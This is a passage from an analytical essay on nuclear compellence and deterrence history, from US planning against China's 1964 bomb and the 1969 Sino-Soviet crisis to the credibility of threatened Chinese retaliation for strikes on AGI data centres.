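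In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the defence secretary a study of compellence, listing ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda, through sabotage, blockade and conventional air raids, to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a single target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, wrote in his covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic" because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then ignore it. The Chiefs also thought a unilateral American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war.

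The Pentagon nevertheless asked the Chiefs that July for a plan to use conventional bombing to delay the programme as long as possible. The plan, finished in December, required many flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also proposed looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites. Meanwhile, the CIA was discussing commando raids with Taiwan. Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without the Chinese shooting down their planes.

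Kennedy hoped above all that Moscow would help, or at least stand aside. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict escalated. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, arguing that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained and that the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963 and September 1964, also without success.

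Some of this became public in the autumn of 1963, when Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to Kennedy and his advisers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China's nuclear programme by whatever means, and that an attack would be technically easy. The records show a good deal of planning but no such decision, and the planners did not think an attack would be easy. Chinese officials could have missed the planning by dismissing Alsop as a mere journalist, or expected an attack that Kennedy never ordered by believing him. Officials in Beijing who read Stokes today have a similar problem, although no comparable American planning is publicly known.

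### What American intelligence got wrong

American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as those of the other nuclear powers had. In 1963 spy planes photographed a heavily guarded uranium-processing plant at Baotou, which the analysts mistook for a plutonium reactor. The fuel for the bomb came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which a commando raid on Baotou would have left intact. The analysts knew about the Lanzhou plant but thought it was too small and behind schedule. It had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964.

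The mistake about the fuel also led analysts to misjudge when China would test. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, which the analysts recognised as part of a test site that could be ready in two months. They still predicted no test before 1965, because they believed that China did not have enough plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists revised the estimate, writing that China could test at any time, probably within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day. Washington did not learn that the bomb had used uranium until American aircraft collected debris from the cloud.

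### The case against acting

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did most to change official thinking. In 1963 he examined what a Chinese bomb would change, which nobody had done thoroughly while Kennedy was calling for action. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. American weapons could reach China, but China could not reach the United States, and he thought China would use nuclear weapons first only if the mainland came under serious attack. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, notes that a major State Department study that October saw "direct military value" for China in a bomb that would deter attacks on its territory.

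In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, on ways of attacking China's nuclear sites. Destroying them would have removed an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build bombs. But the United States might not have found all the targets, and a successful attack would have delayed the programme by only four or five years. Johnson expected China to rebuild, probably underground and behind stronger air defences. China might also have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He warned that, even during a limited war elsewhere in Asia, Beijing or Moscow could mistake bombers heading deep into China for the start of a major attack.

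George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, thought this view was too relaxed. He pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China, so even a small Chinese force would matter. He also thought Robert Johnson underestimated how much a strike would affect other countries' nuclear ambitions. These were serious objections, and India did later build a bomb. But they concern the value of a successful strike, and much of Robert Johnson's case was that a strike might fail.

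In early September 1964, William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, suggested that the secretary of state use a speech to hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, spread fear of war and give Beijing a justification for its bomb.

On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their advice the same day. They left open an attack on the sites if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason, and they wanted to approach Moscow again. Burr and Richelson's document collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) includes Bundy's record of the meeting. It is unclear from the records how much Robert Johnson's analysis influenced the President,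 because he was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted no war with China over Vietnam.

In 1964 China had no weapon that could reach American territory, yet American officials still saw the risk of a wider war as a reason not to attack its nuclear programme. This is only weak evidence against Hu's view that threats to regional targets would not be enough to deter Washington, because many of those officials had also come to see a nuclear China as tolerable. A president who expected a rival's AGI to leave the United States helpless might accept risks that Lyndon Johnson would not.

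Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, and that the forecasts of Chinese caution were much more accurate than Kennedy's fears. On the day of its test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It later sponsored revolutions and built more bombs, but it did not behave as recklessly as Kennedy had imagined.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

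Despite its caution, China was willing to attack the Soviet Union, a fellow communist power that had become its enemy. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the fighting that day killed 31 Soviet border guards. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) finds that China's own nuclear weapons had little influence on the decision to attack. Mao was trying to deter the Soviet Union, which had been building up forces along the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. He thought that one short, violent clash would show that China could not be bullied. Soviet leaders instead saw an unpredictable neighbour willing to attack a far stronger state. On 15 March their forces fought a much larger battle for the island, with tanks, aircraft and rocket launchers.

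Moscow then repeatedly offered talks while reminding China of Soviet nuclear missiles. A radio broadcast in Mandarin described the missiles' range as almost unlimited and mocked China's air force. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied that it was one. Chinese leaders were largely unimpressed. Premier Zhou Enlai called the Soviet moves "an empty show of strength" in a memo to Mao in early April. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to ring Mao on the direct line between the two capitals, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. In April Beijing answered a formal proposal for talks by asking Moscow to calm down.

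The threats became more concrete over the summer. Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, the region where China tested its bombs. Soviet officials also began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department this question over lunch. Stearman replied that the United States would be very concerned and would want to stay out.

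*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the memoranda written after this lunch. The State Department thought the question probably reflected mere curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than "fifty-fifty". Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote on one paper that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Although the US government had heard the question directly, its officials could not agree on whether it was a threat, a request for permission or neither.

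### How Beijing came to believe it

On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about a strike. Gerson regards this as the turning point because he thinks Chinese leaders could dismiss a radio broadcast, but assumed that Moscow would not raise such a plan with foreign governments unless it was serious. He connects Helms's remarks with Chinese orders issued on 27 August to evacuate cities and on 28 August to mobilise in the border provinces.

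The dates fit this explanation less well than Gerson suggests. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the first order may have come before anyone in China had heard of the briefing. Gerson also records a Chinese statement from June that cited an American newspaper on Soviet soundings abroad, so Chinese leaders already had some idea of what Moscow was doing. The bloodshed of 13 August may have changed their minds as much as the news from Washington did. The enquiries probably added to the alarm, but this case is weak evidence that a government can make a threat believable through diplomatic channels alone.

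Unofficial statements added to the confusion. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close KGB connections, wrote in the London *Evening News* that Soviet missiles were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of any attack only afterwards. He held no government post, but the CIA regarded him as an agent of the Soviet state, and his article helped prompt further war preparations in China. Louis's position was more ambiguous than Hu's, since Hu says openly that he speaks for himself, but a foreign reader has to guess at both men's connections.

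### China's counter-threat

China had fewer than ten medium-range nuclear missiles, and a Soviet first strike could have destroyed them. Its leaders therefore relied mainly on a conventional threat. At Beijing airport on 11 September, Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. In a statement on 7 October, the government warned that if "war maniacs" dared "to raid China's strategic sites", China would treat it as war and its 700 million people would resist. Zhou had sent Washington a similar message in 1965, through Pakistan, about American bombing: "that is war, and a war has no boundaries".

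Hu's proposal that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war therefore has a long official history. In 1969 China threatened to draw the Soviet army into an endless land war, which was believable because China had the soldiers and shared a long border with the Soviet Union. China has no border with the United States, so Hu proposes retaliating with missiles instead.

It is hard to say whether the Chinese threat worked. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders were terrified of a mass Chinese invasion. He also described Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov arguing that a few nuclear weapons would hardly destroy a country of China's size, and that China would then fight on relentlessly. But Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks it more likely that the Soviets wanted to frighten China into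 negotiating. If that is right, there was no intended nuclear strike for China to deter, though the Soviets may have considered a conventional air strike more seriously.

### What the Soviet threat achieved

Border talks opened in Beijing on 20 October, and Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. But Moscow was demanding only that China negotiate, which China could do without giving up any territory. Mao had told Zhou as early as March to prepare for negotiations, so he may have needed less persuading than his public replies implied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that the two sides took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement. Nothing in the episode suggests that the same threats could have made China give up its bomb, a much larger demand. An American demand that China close an AGI project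 would be closer to that.

The threat also frightened Chinese leaders far more than Moscow can have intended. Before the airport meeting, some of them suspected that Kosygin's plane would be full of Soviet commandos. Kosygin assured Zhou that Moscow did not want war, but when the leaders studied the minutes, they noticed that he had never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They concluded that his visit was a cover for one. Lin Biao, the defence minister, then expected an attack on 1 October, China's national holiday. He had obstacles put on Beijing's runways and proposed draining a reservoir so that the Soviets could not blow up the dam. Zhou blocked the proposal because the water would have flooded dozens of communities downstream. The holiday passed quietly, which the leaders took as a sign that the attack was still to come.

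China's leaders decided that the next likely moment for a Soviet attack was the arrival of the Soviet negotiators. Mao left for Wuhan in central China, Lin for Suzhou in the east, and other leaders went to bunkers outside Beijing. On 18 October, Lin issued orders without Mao's prior approval, including "launching preparations" for the missile force. Gerson describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on alert. Lin insisted that Mao would have to approve any launch personally, and one of Lin's aides asked for more cautious wording because a single shot could start a world war. Lin did not know exactly what China's nuclear forces consisted of, and his order covered a type of missile that was not yet operational.

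China launched no missiles, and its force was small enough to limit the damage from a mistake. The danger was that Soviet intelligence would notice the preparations and Moscow would have to guess whether China was protecting its missiles or about to fire them. A Soviet attack to prevent a launch would have confirmed Lin's fears. The Soviet threat could work only if Chinese leaders took it seriously, but Moscow could not control how frightened they became, and its assurances no longer calmed them.

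Moscow's threats also helped to bring its two main rivals together. President Nixon had wanted better relations with China before the crisis, but Burr shows that by late summer Chinese officials were sending out feelers to Washington, often while mentioning their fear of a Soviet attack. Kissinger wanted the United States to stay neutral but lean towards China. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and for the rest of the Cold War Moscow faced some cooperation between its two strongest opponents. This setback outweighed what Moscow gained from a border negotiation.

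Gerson finds no support in the archives for an account that has circulated in China since 2010, when a magazine there reported that Nixon had prepared to attack more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow struck China. One planning group suggested raising the alert level of American forces if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, but the administration chose to stay out of the conflict. American nuclear threats therefore do not explain why the Soviet Union never attacked.

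### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Governments have carried out strikes on the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate, but it later put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme. Historians disagree about how much of that expansion the raid caused.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists, and American bombers then hit three of the main sites. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed almost at once. Eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

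In both countries the attackers could accept retaliation because they knew it would not be nuclear. They gained time but did not settle the problem. American officials in 1964 also faced a target without nuclear weapons, but they had to consider China's size, its hold over Taiwan's security and possible support from Moscow.

### Data centres compared with uranium plants

A data centre is a worse target than the Chinese plants of 1964 in several respects. The plant at Lanzhou existed to enrich uranium, whereas a large data centre may serve banks, shops and hospitals while it trains an AI model. AGI also lacks a threshold as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Eleven American monitoring stations detected the electromagnetic pulse of the October 1964 explosion. The CIA misjudged both the fuel and the date of that first test when it had a few specialised plants to watch, so today's analysts have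 little reason to be confident about what a data centre is being used for.

The likely gain from striking data centres is also smaller. Robert Johnson thought that delaying China's nuclear programme by even four or five years would not justify a strike, and China could rebuild its data centres much faster than that if it could get the chips. It could also build the new ones underground, as he expected it to do with its nuclear plants.

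Data centres are commercial, which makes it harder to predict how China would retaliate for a strike on one. In 1969 it was easy to see why a government might go to war over its nuclear weapons. An American planner might doubt that China would go to war over an internet company's building, and so discount the threat. Hu wants Beijing to remove that doubt by announcing in advance how it would respond. The Chinese government has long said that a raid on its strategic sites would mean war, but it has not said publicly whether those sites include data centres.

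China's nuclear forces are the largest difference between the 1960s and today. China had no bomb when President Johnson decided against an attack and fewer than ten missiles when Lin put them on alert, but it now has hundreds of warheads. An American president therefore has much stronger reasons for caution than in 1964. The effect on Chinese leaders in a crisis is less clear. They might stay calmer than Mao and Lin, because they would expect part of their force to survive a first strike. Mao and Lin were also running a country in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, so their fears may be a poor guide to how other leaders would behave. But if Chinese leaders ordered a similar alert today, the United States would have far more weapons to worry about.

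Robert Johnson's objection to a public warning applies almost unchanged to AI data centres. China can read American reports about bombing them, and it can copy its models and spread out its chips long before the United States chooses a target.

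## What makes a threat of retaliation credible

When President Johnson's advisers decided against bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964, they took the possibility of Chinese retaliation into account, though none of them could be sure China would retaliate. A threat can deter a government that thinks the other side is probably bluffing, if retaliation would do great harm and the government does not need to act soon.

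### How much doubt a threat can survive

In the earlier example of a declining state, fighting now was worth 6 minus the cost of the war and waiting was worth 1, so an attack paid only if it cost less than 5. Suppose that a strike costs the attacker 2 if the rival does nothing, and that retaliation would add another 20. An unanswered strike is then worth 6 − 2 = 4, and an answered one is worth 6 − 22 = −16. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at p, the strike is worth on average:

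4 × (1 − p) + (−16) × p = 4 − 20p

Striking is better than waiting only while 4 − 20p is greater than 1. The critical risk is the value of p at which the two are equal:

Critical risk = (value of an unanswered strike − value of waiting) ÷ (value of an unanswered strike − value of an answered strike)

= (4 − 1) ÷ (4 − (−16)) = 0.15

An attacker that sees more than a 15 per cent chance of retaliation is better off not striking. The threat can therefore work even if the attacker thinks its rival is five times as likely to do nothing as to retaliate. The more harm retaliation would do, the less likely it has to seem in order to deter. If retaliation added harm of 100 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent.

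Strikes that only delay a rival are even easier to deter. In the earlier example, a two-year delay was worth at most 1.71. If carrying out the strike took 0.5 off that, the attacker would gain at most 1.21, and about a 6 per cent chance of losing 20 to retaliation would cancel that gain.

The calculation changes if the attacker fears the consequences of waiting. In the next table, the two kinds of strike keep their values of 4 and −16, and only the value of waiting changes.

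| What the attacker expects if it waits | Value of waiting | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its nuclear weapons still protect three-tenths of the stake | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| It loses the whole stake after this year | 1 | 15% |
| It also loses much of what it already has | −10 | 70% |
| It ends up as badly off as after retaliation | −16 | 100% |

An American official who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with AGI should be deterred by even the slightest risk of retaliation, but one who expects Chinese AGI to leave the United States helpless might strike even if retaliation were certain. China can try to make retaliation look more likely or more painful, but it has little control over how much American officials fear Chinese AGI.

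The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the missile that Hu wants to fire at the American homeland, because one conventional warhead would do limited damage. If it reduced the attacker's payoff by only 1, a strike would still be worth 3 even if retaliation were certain, which is more than waiting. Most of the deterrent effect would have to come from the attacks on American bases and from the danger of a much larger war. If such a war would reduce the American payoff by 100, and the missile had a 5 per cent chance of starting one, retaliation would reduce the payoff by 1 + 5 = 6 on average. The critical risk would then be 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent, so Washington would have to think it at least as likely as not that China would fire. But the larger war would also be a disaster for China, which gives Beijing a strong reason not to fire.

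### Why China might not carry out the threat

If the United States bombed several data centres in mainland China, firing a missile at the American homeland would not bring back the chips, and it would invite a heavier attack, perhaps on China's missile force. Chinese leaders might still fire in the hope of discouraging the United States from bombing the rebuilt sites. But if they expected the American response to hurt them more than a second raid, they would do better to rebuild and retaliate in a quieter way, and American planners can work this out before they attack.

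The United States had the same problem in the 1950s. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened in 1954 to answer even minor aggression against America's allies with general nuclear war. Critics replied that a president would then have to choose between suicide and surrender, and that Moscow might expect surrender. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, thought any threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out is somewhat implausible for the same reason. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), he lists four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it fails to act, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

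The economist Thomas Schelling did the most to develop the idea of binding oneself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), he describes stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, or making retaliation a matter of national honour. The standard example of a trip wire is the small American force in West Berlin. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Schelling wanted a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement when the time came to carry it out.

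Hu's proposal that China treat any American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war is a commitment of this kind. Only China's leaders can make it, and it would bind them only if breaking it would hurt them. They also have good reasons not to make it, because it would oblige them to go to war over a raid that destroyed one half-empty building, or over an explosion whose cause was still uncertain.

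Another drawback, which Schelling noticed, is that a government that expects all-out retaliation for any attack, and decides to attack anyway, has every reason to begin with an all-out attack. Hu's rule might therefore prevent some small strikes but turn others into large ones. If Washington believed that bombing three data centres would bring missiles down on its bases and homeland, its planners would want to destroy as many of those missiles as possible in the first hour.

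Reiter argues that governments understand these dangers and nearly always avoid tying their hands. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language loose enough to let a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He also doubts that Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe as trip wires. In his view, leaders fear being dragged into "the wrong war" more than they fear that an opponent will doubt them. They sometimes bind themselves, but as loosely as they can. If Reiter is right, Beijing is unlikely to adopt Hu's rule as written, and if it did, American officials would have good reason to doubt that the rule left Beijing no way out.

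### Leaving something to chance

Schelling argued that even when nobody would believe a state would deliberately choose to retaliate, it can make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by creating a danger that neither side fully controls. The usual illustration is two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, with a prize for whoever holds out longer. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can start dancing near the edge. An account on the History News Network describes this as using probability to divide a threat that seems indivisible. The dancer wins by accepting a greater risk of falling than the other person will.

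The critical risk also applies when retaliation could happen by accident rather than by decision. In the first example, Washington would be deterred if a strike created more than a 15 per cent chance of events that led to the same harm, even if it doubted that China would choose to retaliate. China could raise that chance by dispersing its missile launchers during a crisis, or by letting regional commanders act if they lost contact with Beijing. China would face the same danger, so the method favours the side that cares more about the outcome.

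Reiter disputes this theory. He finds that inadvertent escalation to war has been extremely rare since 1945, that states never deliberately create a risk of it to pressure an opponent, and that fear of it has almost never made anyone back down. He also thinks the Cuban missile crisis was much less dangerous than most people believe.

His evidence about what leaders intend is more persuasive than his evidence about the size of the risk. If thirty serious crises had each carried a 2 per cent chance of accidental war, the chance of getting through all of them without a war would still have been about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). A 2 per cent risk is also large enough to matter when the possible loss is a nuclear war. In 1969 Lin Biao ordered an alert without Mao's prior approval, which was the sort of loss of control Schelling had in mind, though Moscow had not set out to provoke it.

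### Delegated and automatic retaliation

Leaders who might lose their nerve can hand the decision to someone else. Schelling mentions 1950s proposals for "nuclear sharing", which would have placed weapons with the governments most determined to use them. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker. Reiter, in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), argues that Perimeter did not give a computer the power to start a war, because an officer still had to act. He finds that no state has ever given a computer that power.

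Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine, rather than a person, controls the launch. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its troops with missiles or aircraft. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch the weapon automatically. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about Putin. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher.

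The effect was less clear in two more demanding tests. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. They then tested both versions on 117 members of the British Parliament. The politicians estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in either case, yet their support for defying Russia was nine percentage points lower when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for the computer, or thought backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters.

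All three experiments told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, but American officials would seldom have such confirmation. Hu does not mention automatic launch, and China has made some public commitment to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover conventional missiles, so Beijing could in principle allow a regional commander to fire at a particular air base after an attack on the mainland. Americans might well believe that threat, but a commander who mistook an accident for an attack could start a war.

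### Smaller replies and home territory

A defender can also make its threat more believable by threatening less damage. Suppose China promised only to destroy American data centres worth about as much as those it had lost, which would add 6 to the attacker's costs. The critical risk would be 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent, so Washington would hold back if it thought there was a 70 per cent chance of such a reply. It would still attack if China instead threatened a reply costing 20 that Washington thought only 10 per cent likely. The smaller threat works better because China would be more willing to carry it out.

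Hu lists American data centres in the Asia-Pacific among the first targets, and this part of his plan looks like a reply in kind. But these data centres are in other countries, such as Japan, Singapore and Australia. To hit them, China would have to attack states that may have had no part in the American strike, which might bring them into the war.

A missile strike on the American homeland could be considered proportionate for a different reason. Hu's rule is that an attack on one country's mainland should be answered with an attack on the other's, and a Chinese reader could find that fair. Many Americans would instead compare the weapons, and see an air raid on a few commercial buildings answered with an intercontinental missile fired at an American city or base, which no country has ever done. If each government thinks its own last move was proportionate, each will see the next blow as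 an escalation it has to answer.

Hu's threat is easier to believe than most of the threats that worried Cold War theorists, because it concerns China's own territory. The United States had to persuade Moscow that a president would risk New York for West Berlin, but a state threatening to retaliate for an attack on itself does not face that problem. Schwartz and Horowitz note that even scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats tend to make an exception for self-defence against an attack that endangers a country's existence. An air raid on data centres would fall well short of that, so the exception does not fully cover Hu's case. Still, China would care much more about foreign bombs falling on its mainland than about the value of the buildings destroyed.

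### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that is bluffing can use the same words as one that is serious. Theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false, and look for signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, as with a public ultimatum, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. A leader who issues an ultimatum loses nothing if the opponent gives way. Money spent on mobilisation is gone whatever happens, but it leaves the leader freer to back down than an ultimatum would.

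Fearon expected leaders to prefer tying their hands when they could, although this increases the risk of war. Reiter finds that they are more likely to sink costs, because this keeps their freedom of action. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types, instalment costs and reducible costs. A state pays instalment costs bit by bit after sending the signal, as with the upkeep of a garrison. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

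Hu's post is cheap talk because it does not commit the Chinese state to retaliate. If the United States bombed a data centre and China did nothing, Hu would look foolish, but no official would have broken a promise. China could send a costlier signal by building and openly testing a conventional version of one of its long-range missiles, which would also show that the weapon worked. The nuclear build-up that Hu wants would cost far more, but the United States would learn little from it about data centres, since China has other reasons to build warheads. Moving important computers underground might be the most useful signal, because it would show that China took the danger seriously while also protecting some of the chips.

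### The price of backing down

Fearon used the term "audience costs" for the penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat and then backing down. In his theory, elected leaders face larger penalties, so foreign governments should take their threats more seriously. This is hard to test because leaders who fear the penalty will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the cases that would reveal it may never occur.

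Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, used surveys to get around this difficulty. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007), he asked American adults to judge a president's response to one country invading another. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and did, while others read that the president had threatened to push the invader back but sent no troops. The invader won in both versions. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and it rose further if the president had escalated before backing down. Respondents who disapproved cited the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

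Tomz's experiment shows that people dislike empty threats when asked about one in a questionnaire, but not that they dislike them enough to make a president fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that a leader has to compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war, which Tomz did not measure. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating might lose more by starting a war that went badly.

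Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined the crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. Leaders seldom made threats specific enough to commit themselves to a particular response. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", a promise it could keep in many ways. A leader who wants to back down can also say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. Snyder and Borghard also cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could cite new information.

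They also argue that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader has been consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they chose because the ultimatum was unusually clear, the leader who backed down escaped punishment. Even when a government seems trapped by its own threat, public anger may have come before the threat. In 1898 Britain published its uncompromising letters to France during a dispute over Fashoda, on the Nile. The British public was already furious about the French advance, and ministers had been pressing a more flexible prime minister to stand firm, though other scholars have treated the publication as a deliberate move by the government to tie its own hands.

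The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. His test, quoted in the course notes *Audience costs*, is that the opponent "has to understand" that a democratic leader would find it hard to give way, and he found little evidence that opponents reasoned like this. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objects that Trachtenberg tested Fearon's original version of the theory and ignored later improvements, and that his reading of several cases is unpersuasive. Slantchev's first point is fair, but if opponents did believe what the theory says they believe, there should be some evidence of it in what they said to each other.

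The argument is not settled. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) uses a statistical model of repeated disputes and finds that higher audience costs would encourage a country to start more disputes but would make the world more peaceful overall. This finding supports the idea that firm commitments keep the peace, but only if the model fairly represents how governments behave.

The most relevant finding for China is Snyder and Borghard's observation that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. This suggests that an American raid on the mainland would put Chinese leaders under pressure to respond even if none of them had mentioned data centres. An official version of Hu's threat might then add little to that pressure, while making it harder for them to choose a smaller response. This leaves open how far Chinese leaders answer to public opinion.

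### Power, interests and past behaviour

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press concludes that leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He was testing the belief, held by many officials, that a country that backs down once will not be believed the next time. He used records of what leaders said in private about their opponents, covering German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew.

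However, a 2015 study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had recently backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Both findings could be true, because a reputation for weakness might tempt a rival to start a dispute even if its leaders then talk mostly about missiles and interests.

In his post, Hu judges the United States by its past behaviour. He says that it used force to change Venezuela's policy towards China and pressed Panama to take canal ports away from a Hong Kong company, and he concludes that it might one day bomb data centres. An American could use similar reasoning to conclude that China would not retaliate with force, because it did not do so when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people. On Press's view, past behaviour is the wrong evidence in both cases. Venezuela could not hit back at the American homeland,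 and China was much weaker in 1999 than it is now. Washington also said that the embassy bombing was a mistake, which it could hardly say of a raid on several data centres.

Hu's threat is fairly credible by Press's two tests, because China has a great deal at stake in its own mainland and has the missiles to reach American bases in the region. The single missile aimed at the American homeland is less certain to arrive. The United States keeps several dozen interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack from North Korea, and they might also stop a single Chinese missile. China could fire more missiles to be sure that one got through, but a larger salvo would look more like the start of a nuclear war.

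An obvious strong interest may also do less to deter an attack in a crisis than in calm times. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) explains that states choose which disputes to start. Most governments would never consider bombing China, because they know how much it would care. A government that had weighed this and was still preparing to strike would probably be unusually determined or unusually afraid of waiting, so the threat of retaliation would affect it less than it affects more cautious governments.

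## What missile threats against homelands have achieved since 1956

Hu's choice of weapon is unusual, but governments have been threatening one another's homelands with missiles for seventy years. To assess each case, it helps to know exactly what the government threatened, whether it could have carried out the threat, whether the target believed it, what the target did next, and how the target changed its own forces. Most of these threats came with other kinds of pressure, so it is easy to overstate their effect.

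### The rocket letters of 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a plan made with Britain and France, whose aircraft joined the attack two days later. On 5 November, as British and French paratroops were landing, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to London and Paris. *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956) contains the texts. Bulganin asked the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, what position Britain would have been in if stronger states had attacked it using "rocket techniques", and said the Soviet Union was "fully determined to crush the aggressors". His letter to the French premier, Guy Mollet, spoke of "modern and terrible means of destruction". Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November.

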